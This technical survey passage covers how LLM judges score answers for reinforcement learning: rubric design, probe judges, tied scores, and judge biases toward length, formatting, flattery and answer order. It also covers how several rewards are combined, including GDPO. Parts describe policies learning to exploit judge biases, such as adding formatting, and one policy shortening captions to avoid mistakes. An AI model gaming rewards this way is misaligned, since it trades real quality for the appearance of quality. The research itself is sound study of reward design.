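Developers rarely publish their whole recipe, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 family of models. The judge for general chat is Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, with its step-by-step thinking mode turned off. It accepts up to 32,768 tokens of input and generates up to 2,048.

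The template lists what the judge should consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity, an appropriate level of detail and whether the answer follows the user's explicit constraints. The judge writes a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10, which becomes a reward between 0 and 1. When there is a reference answer, the template includes it, with a note that any valid variation can also get full marks. Otherwise the judge rates the answer without one.

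The chat prompts come from a set of college-level questions with expert answers, the Tülu 3 training data, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to make the Tülu 3 requests clearer and to extract reference answers. Chat prompts make up about 20% of the reinforcement learning prompts for the Think models, which reason at length before they answer, and 29% for the Instruct models, which answer directly.

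Programs, rather than the judge, score the other prompts: mathematics, code and requests with checkable constraints. An answer to a constraint prompt gets a reward of 1 only if it meets every constraint. Because each prompt has only one kind of reward, nobody has to decide how to weigh a missed word limit against style, but the reward for a constraint prompt does not measure the quality of the answer beyond those constraints.

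When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on constraint prompts, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose, the same trade-off that Pyatkin and colleagues had seen. Training on the full mixture kept both scores high, which the researchers credit to the judge's reward. The mixture also contained mathematics and code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect. Even with the judge, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 before reinforcement learning to 59.8 after it.

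The training algorithm omits the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation. Ettinger and colleagues report that omitting the KL penalty did not cause over-optimisation, even though some of the rewards were a judge's opinions.

### Does a rubric beat an overall score?

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the main designs directly, except for pairwise matches. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Larger models wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, and gpt-4o-mini was the judge. Each criterion's label set its weight: 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls.

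They tried two ways of using the rubric. In one, the judge checked each criterion and code computed the weighted sum. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating did best overall. It improved the policy's score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with a rating given without a rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

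The HealthBench figure calls for some caution because gpt-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the test. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because its questions have known correct answers.

A second experiment separates the value of the rubric from the value of the reference answer. The policies trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and answered 1,000 others:

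| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rating with a rubric written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rating with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement over the plain rating comes from access to a reference answer. Turning the reference into a rubric adds another four points. A rubric written without a reference does about as well as showing the judge the reference, although Gunjal and colleagues describe all their rubric methods as clearly better. The weights mattered little. In another comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls had no effect on the score, which the researchers suspect is because a language model struggles to predict which mistakes a policy will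 make.

### Writing better rubrics

Rubrics can also make a judge worse. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two answers. Without a rubric, GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6% of the time. With a rubric it wrote from the prompt alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%, worse than guessing. When it could see sample answers while writing the rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

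The RRD method refines such rubrics in a loop. It begins with eight sample answers from strong models and a first list of criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, a language model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most good answers meet can't be used to tell them apart. For example, "explains the risks" might become "names the most common side effect" and "says when to see a doctor".

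One filter then discards any criterion that favours a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and another discards near-duplicates. The loop stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

A longer rubric creates a new problem, because "clear", "easy to follow" and "well organised" are nearly the same criterion counted three times. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability that the rubric picks the wrong answer of a pair:

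$$P(\text{error})\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^{\top}\mu)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}\right)$$

The vector $w$ holds the weights, and $\mu$ measures how well each criterion predicts the better answer. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the criteria's errors vary and how much they overlap. Shared errors enlarge the denominator, which weakens the bound. This form of the bound applies when the errors behave the same way whichever answer is better.

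Estimating $\mu$ requires human labels, but the overlap between criteria can be estimated from unlabelled answers. RRD therefore sets $w=\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8, a third is unrelated to both, and all three have equal variance, the weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1. GPT-4o's accuracy was 73.3% with RRD's weights and 70.0% with equal weights for all the criteria in the refined rubric.

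Shen and colleagues then used the rubrics to train Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 WildChat prompts, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. For Qwen3-4B, the reward rose by up to 160%, compared with 10 to 20% for older kinds of rubric. These percentages are hard to compare because each policy's reward came from a different rubric. The results on HealthBench-Hard, which uses rubrics written by physicians, are better evidence. Qwen3-4B gained 16 points there for following instructions, 12.5 for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy.

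The filter that relies on the strong model is especially weak for style rewards, because if that model favors headings, a criterion that rewards headings will pass. It's also unclear how much this work would help newer judges. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists JudgeBench scores of 90.9 and 87.0 for Qwen 3.6-27B under two conditions, far above GPT-4o's 55.6.

### Small models as judges

Checking one narrow criterion is easier than rating a whole answer, so a small model might be good enough. Xie and colleagues found that small Qwen3 models often hold information internally that is missing from their written verdicts. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the last token of the template and predicts whether the answer meets the criterion. They used labels from GPT-4o to train the probe and left the language model unchanged. On the science rubrics,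 the 1.7-billion-parameter model's macro-F1 was 0.835 with a probe, compared with 0.443 for written verdicts.

They used this probe as the reward for training Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions. The policy's rubric score, as graded by GPT-4o, rose from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with written verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter model instead reached 0.594, and the judging took 10.7 times as long. The probe cut total training time by only about a fifth, because the policy still had to write its answers.

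The comparison somewhat favours the probe, since GPT-4o both labelled the probe's training data and graded the final policies. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases, so the improvement over the starting point seems real. It is unclear whether such a probe would work for conversational style. When Xie and colleagues applied a probe trained on science to medical rubrics, its macro-F1 was 0.718, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine.

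### Tied scores and the value of accuracy

When every answer in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Partial ties also lose information. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group in which six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, which leaves 15 of the 28 possible pairs tied. The six top answers each get an advantage of about +0.47, however much they differ in quality, and the worst gets −2.56, so the policy learns little except to avoid the worst answer.

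Ties are common when verdicts are coarse. If 90% of a policy's answers meet a criterion, all the answers in a group of eight will meet it 43% of the time. Such a group still takes as much compute to generate and judge as any other. Ettinger and colleagues discard these groups and draw new prompts until the batch is full.

Ties also explain why an accurate judge can give a poor training signal. A judge that always answered "yes" would be right 90% of the time on that criterion, but no policy could learn anything from it, because GRPO uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt.

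Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this by having the judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false. They trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and science questions, and a stronger model graded the results. Ratings made ties rarer in all eight settings. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they matched the verdicts of three stronger models less often than the true-or-false answers did. With a weaker 3-billion-parameter judge, ratings produced the better policy in only three of eight. Many of the differences are about as small as the variation between repeated runs.

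Most templates, including Olmo 3's, ask for an explanation before the score, but in this study, asking for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then base its verdict on it. Checking all the criteria in one call saves a lot of compute, but in all eight settings it led to more groups with identical scores. It also made the 3-billion-parameter judge more lenient.

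Xie and colleagues' probes are the most striking case of accuracy and usefulness coming apart:

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The probes used in training were fitted separately, on fewer labels. The most accurate judge produced the worst trained policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes may have scored many of the policy's answers close to the limit, which left little difference within each group. They chose their judge by training a policy with each candidate, which takes a lot of compute. A first test that takes less compute is to run each candidate judge on groups of the policy's answers and see how widely the scores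 spread.

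## Which features of style, length and formatting do judges favour?

Differences between a judge's scores help training only if they reflect quality. Before anyone trains a policy against a judge, researchers check this by giving it fixed answers and looking at which features raise the score. The results can be hard to interpret because some of these features often go along with quality. In *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the answers GPT-4 preferred averaged 325 words, and the ones it rejected averaged 239. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, also preferred longer answers (192 words against 160). GPT-4 and the voters may have liked length for its own sake, or the longer answers may have covered points that the shorter ones missed.

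### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct way to separate the two is to rewrite an answer so that only one feature changes, then see whether the judge's verdict changes. A language model usually does the rewriting and may alter other things too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore rewrote each answer twice, first adding the feature and then taking it out again. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

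Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started from pairs of answers that people had already ranked. For features such as length and tone, they added the feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. They kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the better answer was still better. This filter probably makes the test understate biases that Gemini shares, because it removes the pairs that Gemini misjudged. The table gives the percentage of each judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong. In the order column, the only change was to put the better answer second.

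| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Flattery or agreement | Emotional tone | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 22.3 | 52.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 26.9 | 10.6 | 45.8 |
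| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5 | 22.2 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 6.5 | n/a |

The last judge is a reward model, which scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect its scores. The last four judges are open-weight. A judge's accuracy on unaltered pairs predicts its biases poorly. Two reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B were both right about 83% of the time, but the added features misled one in 11.4% of cases and the other in 23.3%.

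These figures have two weaknesses. A judge sometimes changes its verdict when given the same prompt again, and the table counts those changes as bias. Also, the added feature is always on the worse answer, so a judge that penalises the feature will reject that answer more firmly and look unbiased.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, dealt with both problems in tests published in October 2026. They sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. If a rewrite changes 26 of 100 verdicts and repetition changes 10, the measured bias is 16. They also put padding, invented citations and emotional language on either answer. The next table shows how many percentage points the altered answer gained or lost in the judge's verdicts:

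| Judge | Padding on worse answer | Padding on better answer | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer | Emotion on worse answer | Emotion on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 | +12 | +6 | +5 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 | −13 | −14 | 0 | −61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 | −22 | −38 | −2 | −70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 | −19 | −36 | −1 | −55 |
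| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 | −36 | −32 | −4 | −77 |

The newer judges already rejected the worse answer nearly every time, so adding padding or emotion to it could lower its win rate only slightly. The small numbers for these features therefore don't mean that the judges ignore them.

### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

In a 2024 study, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took answers that contained a given format, removed only that format, and had judges compare the two versions, with 200 pairs for each format. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the format 89.5% of the time for bold text, 75.8% for lists, 87.3% for links and 86.8% for emojis.

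Most of the leading reward models of the time favoured bold text as much as GPT-4 did, but their preference for emojis varied widely. One chose the version with emojis 97% of the time, while another chose it 15% of the time. Human voters on Chatbot Arena also favoured bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4, and the researchers found no similar human preference for emojis or links.

The study also showed that a small amount of data can create such a bias. After the researchers removed every answer with a list from the training data, the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time, close to neutral. They then added pairs in which the version with a list won, making up 0.7% of the data, and the figure rose to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Policies trained against the biased reward models used more of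 both formats.

Judges from 2025 still strongly preferred formatting. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five of them the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple markup for headings, bullets and bold text. Each pair appeared in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 is neutral and 1 means markdown always won. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and the open-weight Llama 3.3-70B 0.40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at 0.10.

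The preference depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions, but showed no preference in creative writing. Zhou and colleagues found that formatting misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Skywork reward model more often than any other feature in the table. Both Zhou and colleagues and Soumik treated formatting as a whole, so their results don't show whether emojis alone would still sway a current judge.

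### Length

Older judges mostly rewarded length, but newer ones differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers. Soumik had a model expand 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178, adding elaboration but no new facts. On the same scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean a preference for the longer version, three judges rewarded the filler: Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. All five could recognise a more complete answer. In a second set, which paired full answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length, each judge chose the full answer at least 88% of the time.

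By contrast, all five of the 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised padding, although they were instructed to ignore length. The kind of text added may partly explain the difference. Lukassen and colleagues added plainly redundant sentences, which do make an answer less clear, while Soumik's expansions looked like extra detail. The size and age of the judge probably matter too. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to be an attractive judge for training, was misled by length in 41% of cases, so a model like it may not penalise padding as the larger models did.

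*Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives an even more reassuring result, with a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. But it used only one template and one measure of length, and the paper warns against generalising from it. The template can change the result a good deal. When Soumik asked for step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's preference for the longer version rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49.

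Length bias has also reversed in some newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones that were either concise (about 170 words) or padded to about 480. An older reward model preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent a bias towards length, preferred the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded.

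### Confident, flattering and emotional language

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of expressed confidence by adding an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer. When they added it to the correct answer, the accuracy of the five reward models fell by 22.6% on average. Some penalty is reasonable, since a direct correct answer is more useful than a hesitant one. But all five models still preferred the direct answer when both answers were wrong, even though hedging should have been an advantage in that case.

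The test for agreement with the user included only questions that the reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured that answer in 24% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) to 63% (the older model) of cases.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had people and language-model judges choose between a neutral answer and a version that praised the user's question or agreed excessively. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time. The four reward models in the study matched human choices on flattery much more closely, but for vague answers and needless jargon they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

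Emotional language had the largest effect in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. They used cheerful, sad, angry and fearful versions, and all the 2026 judges strongly penalised them. Zhou and colleagues' low figures for emotional tone are consistent with this, because their test put the emotion in the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues point out that a furious explanation of a price calculation may also be less clear, so tone may not account for the whole effect. The penalty for citations is also hard to interpret, because the citations were fake and judges should penalise fake sources.

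### The order of answers

In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, swapping the two answers changed 37 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and at most 6 for the five models from 2026. Some judges are still sensitive to answer order, as the figures for Qwen3-8B and Kimi-K2 show.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. Swapping the order of the answers changed between 8 and 24 of 100 verdicts. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes this order bias.

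When the order was changed, or a fake citation, emotional language or a claim that most people preferred one answer was added, the typical model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts. A count of changed verdicts misses these shifts, but they directly affect the advantages if training uses the probability as the reward.

Most of these features mainly changed close decisions. 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Citations on the better answer and emotional language also overturned confident verdicts. Close decisions become more common during training as the answers in a group grow more alike.

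### Text like the judge's own

A judge may also prefer text from its own model family. Higher scores for its own answers don't prove this, because a strong model's answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a reference judgement of quality from the score the judge gives its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) instead compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

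Such corrections can make the effect disappear. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), seven of ten judges rated their own selections above those of other models. The difference was significant for Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated their own significantly lower. After adjusting for quality, the study found no significant preference overall, although individual judges varied a lot. The question is still open, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other work from 2026 in which judges grading with rubrics did favour their own model family.

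In GRPO, a fixed bonus for the policy's family would cancel out, but a bias can still affect training if the judge favours whichever answers in a group sound most like a particular model. Fein and colleagues measured something close to this by correlating the reward with how much more probable each text was under one language model than under a panel of others. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative.

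### Correcting a ranking for length and style

Rewriting answers takes effort, and a public leaderboard has to rank models by the answers they actually gave. The usual solution is to correct the results statistically. Dubois and colleagues did this for length in AlpacaEval in 2024, and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang did it for length and formatting in Chatbot Arena in the same year. In simplified form, both methods fit a logistic regression:

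$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}=\theta_A-\theta_B+\beta\,d_{\text{length}}+\sum_k\gamma_k\,d_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that model $A$'s answer beats model $B$'s. The $\theta$ terms are the strengths of the models, and $d_{\text{length}}$ is the scaled difference in length between the answers. Each $d_k$ is the difference in another feature, such as the number of headings, bold phrases or list items. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\gamma_k$ measure how much these differences affect the verdict. Setting all the differences to zero leaves only $\theta_A-\theta_B$, which gives the corrected win rate.

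Suppose $A$ beats $B$ in 64% of comparisons, $A$'s answers are one unit longer, both models format their answers the same way, and $\beta$ is 0.4. A win rate of 64% is a log-odds of 0.58. Subtracting 0.4 for the extra length leaves 0.18, which is a win rate of 54%.

This is fair only if all of $\beta$ is bias. If $A$'s answers are longer because they contain more useful information, and half of $\beta$ reflects that, the fair win rate is 59%. The regression can't separate the two effects because it has no measure of content. Estimating $\beta$ also requires comparisons in which the difference in length varies. If the only data come from these two models and $A$ is always longer by the same amount, the results could be explained equally well by $A$ being better or by the judge preferring longer answers.

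Attempts to reduce length bias can overcorrect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which two methods made reward models less sensitive to length. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer.

The simple regression also assumes that a feature has the same effect on every request. Soumik's results contradict this for markdown. A single coefficient for Claude Sonnet 4 would correct too little on mathematics and too much on stories. The method also corrects only for features that someone chose to count, and these normally don't include flattery or confidence.

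A length correction that works for a leaderboard may not work for a reward. Fein and colleagues point out that removing a correlation with length across all prompts need not remove it among answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares only those answers. For one Skywork reward model, the correlation between reward and length was 0.27 across a broad benchmark. For five reward models, the average size of the correlation among 64 answers to the same prompt was 0.10. These figures come from different datasets, but they show why a developer should measure length bias among answers to the same prompt.

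### Is it wrong to like formatting?

All of these tests need a standard for how much a judge should favour a feature. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues treated 50% as neutral, which assumes that bold text or a list never helps the reader. That seems too strict, because numbered steps make software installation instructions easier to follow, and a judge is right to prefer them there.

Human preferences are a more sensible standard, but the two studies that used them disagree. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. In Soumik's study, people chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it for 73 to 97% of the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the majority of three votes, but that would raise a 57% preference only to about 60%. The material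 probably explains more of the disagreement, since their questions were short and factual-style, while Soumik's included creative writing. Soumik's human test was also very small, with 30 pairs and two people, one of them the author, and the two agreed only 53% of the time.

Another approach uses real cases in which people rejected the more elaborate answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes such cases from about 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes and checks whether a reward model agrees with the voter. This avoids having to rewrite answers, but a reward model that always preferred short, plain text would do very well on this test.

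A judge's preference for lists is clearly a bias when it outweighs the content. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found examples in which bold text led GPT-4 to prefer the answer with worse content. Preferring lists is also a bias when the user has asked for plain prose. When two answers have the same content and the user hasn't asked for a particular style, it is fairer to call the preference a taste and ask how many users share it.

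A preference that most people share can still make a poor reward. If 60% of people prefer lists for a certain kind of question, a judge that always chooses the list agrees with the majority. A policy trained against that judge would learn to answer all such questions with lists, even for the 40% who don't prefer them.

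## How are several scores combined into one training signal?

The effect of a judge's bias toward lists on the policy depends on how heavily the judge's score is weighted against the other scores. GRPO needs one advantage per answer, so developers who score answers for quality, format and length must combine those scores at some point. Most add the scores before computing advantages. Others combine the advantages, the parameter updates or separately trained policies.

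### The weighted sum in a real recipe

Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, published a complete formula in April 2026 for a family of open models that answer questions about images. The reward for an answer is:

$$R = 0.8\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{overlong}}$$

The accuracy term $R_{\text{acc}}$ comes from one of ten checks, depending on the prompt, ranging from matching a multiple-choice letter to a judge's rating. The format term $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is normally 1 if the reasoning and the final answer are each inside the required tags, and 0 otherwise. The last term, a length penalty, is zero for most answers but falls steadily to −1 as an answer's length increases over the last 2,048 tokens before the maximum.

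For one dataset of instructions, the accuracy term is itself an equal blend of a program's score and a judge's:

$$R_{\text{acc}} = 0.5\,R_{\text{inst}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{judge}}, \qquad R_{\text{judge}} = \frac{s-1}{9}$$

Here $R_{\text{inst}}$ is the share of checkable constraints the answer meets, and $s$ is the score from 1 to 10 that Qwen3-32B, the same judge as in Olmo 3, gives the answer. If an answer meets three of four constraints, scores an 8 and has the right format and length, its accuracy term is 0.76 and its total reward is 0.81.

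The weights determine how much each score counts relative to the others. One point from the judge adds 0.044 to the total, satisfying one of four constraints adds 0.1, and using the correct format adds 0.2. An answer in the wrong format would therefore need about four and a half extra points from the judge to compensate. An answer that reaches the maximum length loses 1, which equals the maximum total of all the other terms.

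Sarch and colleagues tested this scheme as a whole. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.4 on their benchmarks before training and 57.2 after training with the scheme. When a single mathematics checker supplied the accuracy score instead, the trained model averaged 51.8. These results support using a suitable check for each kind of prompt, but they don't show that 0.5 and 0.2 are good weights.

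Only about 17,000 of the 600,000 training prompts use the blend. For most of the others, a single check determines the accuracy score, so the balance between skills depends on how many prompts of each kind are included. Training the same 7-billion-parameter model on just one of the other five task categories lowered its captioning and instruction-following score by 15.8 to 35.5 points. Spreading the same number of prompts over all six categories raised the score in every category.

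### One group under three rules

A weight fixes what each point of a score is worth. But GRPO uses only the differences within a group, so a score's influence also depends on how much it varies there. Suppose a user asks for an explanation in plain prose and the policy writes four answers. The judge scores their quality, and a program gives 1 for prose and 0 for bullet points. The last three columns show the advantages under three rules, where "normalise" means applying GRPO's formula for advantages:

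| Answer | Judge | Format | Add, then normalise | Normalise each, then add | Count the judge only if format passes, then add and normalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | −0.37 | +0.34 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | +1.10 | +1.45 | +1.12 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | +0.73 | +0.55 | +0.87 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | −1.46 | −2.34 | −1.00 |

Answer A is the best written of the four, but it isn't written in prose, which the prompt requested. Its judge score is 0.3 above the average and its format score is 0.5 below, so a plain sum puts it below average overall. But the judge's scores are less spread out than the format scores, with a standard deviation of 0.22 against 0.5. Measured in standard deviations, A is 1.34 above average on quality and only 1 below on format, so normalising each score before adding puts it above average overall. In this group, normalising first gives the judge's score 2.2 times as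 much weight relative to the format score as a plain sum does.

Under the last rule, A gets no credit for its quality and ties with D. This is called gating, where one score counts only if another reaches a threshold.

The best rule depends on why the format matters. If the user asked for prose, giving A a positive advantage trains the policy to ignore an instruction when the content is good. If prose is only a house style, treating an excellent answer like the worst one seems wasteful.

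### GDPO: normalising each score separately

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which normalises each score before adding them together. They designed it to avoid the loss of information that comes from adding the scores first.

In the simplest case, two answers are each scored by two pass-or-fail checks. If one answer passes neither check and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If the second answer passes both checks instead, the advantages are still −1 and +1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. There are six possible pairs of totals, but under GRPO either the answers tie or the lower-scoring one gets −1 and the other +1.

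GDPO computes a separate advantage for each reward $k$, adds these with weights $w_k$, and then rescales over the whole batch of prompts:

$$A_i^{(k)}=\frac{r_i^{(k)}-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{group}}(r^{(k)})}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{group}}(r^{(k)})},\qquad A_i=\sum_k w_k A_i^{(k)},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon}$$

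When one response passes both checks and the other passes neither, their advantages before the batch step are now +2 and −2. When the better response passes only one check, they are +1 and −1. The batch step preserves this difference because it divides every group's advantages by the same number. It also keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, some training runs failed to converge.

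GDPO does not remove every tie. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two answers pass only the first of two checks and a third passes only the second. The totals are equal, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here. It does for each check separately, but the advantages are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first check and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 for the second, so they cancel when the checks have equal weights. Within any single group, GDPO is still a weighted sum of the scores, with weights that adjust to the spread of each score.

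#### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues used three kinds of task to compare GDPO with adding the rewards first. In tool calling, the model must call software functions with the right names and parameters. One reward, from −3 to 3, scored the correctness of the calls, and another was 1 if the output had the required structure. In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy and the percentage of answers that kept to the required structure or token limit. The mathematics results are for AIME, a set of hard competition problems.

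| Task and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Rule kept before | Rule kept, GRPO | Rule kept, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tools, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 8.5 | 89.2 | 93.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 14.4 | 97.9 | 99.8 |
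| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 28.7 | 97.5 | 99.9 |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. Part of the gain there may come from rescaling, since one reward spans six points and the other only one, so a well-chosen fixed weight might achieve something similar. A simpler remedy, omitting the division by the standard deviation, did badly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never produced the correct structure, and its accuracy was 29.3%.

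In mathematics, GDPO and GRPO both brought the smallest model to nearly the maximum score for length within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. All three models were still less accurate on AIME after training with either method than before, so GDPO reduced the loss of accuracy from shorter answers but did not eliminate it. On the four easier mathematics tests, the two methods performed similarly for the larger models, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead.

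The coding experiment used three rewards: the share of tests passed, a length reward and a reward for code that runs without errors. Accuracy was about the same with GDPO and GRPO, but GDPO led to fewer violations of the other two requirements. On one set of programming-contest problems, for example, answers passed 65.6% of tests with either method. With GDPO, 15.8% of answers exceeded the length limit and 2.5% had faulty code, compared with 19.3% and 3.9% with GRPO.

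None of these tests involved chat, and none of the rewards came from a judge.

### Does GDPO help with judges' scores?

The closest evidence comes from *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to describe images. A judge gave each description three scores: the share of its statements that were correct and referred to something visible, the share of a reference description's content it covered, and the quality of its language. GDPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on a measure of correctness and completeness from 43.3 to 52.0. Adding the three scores first instead lowered it to 38.0. The resulting model's descriptions were also about a quarter shorter than before training, which suggests that it had learned to avoid mistakes by leaving things out.

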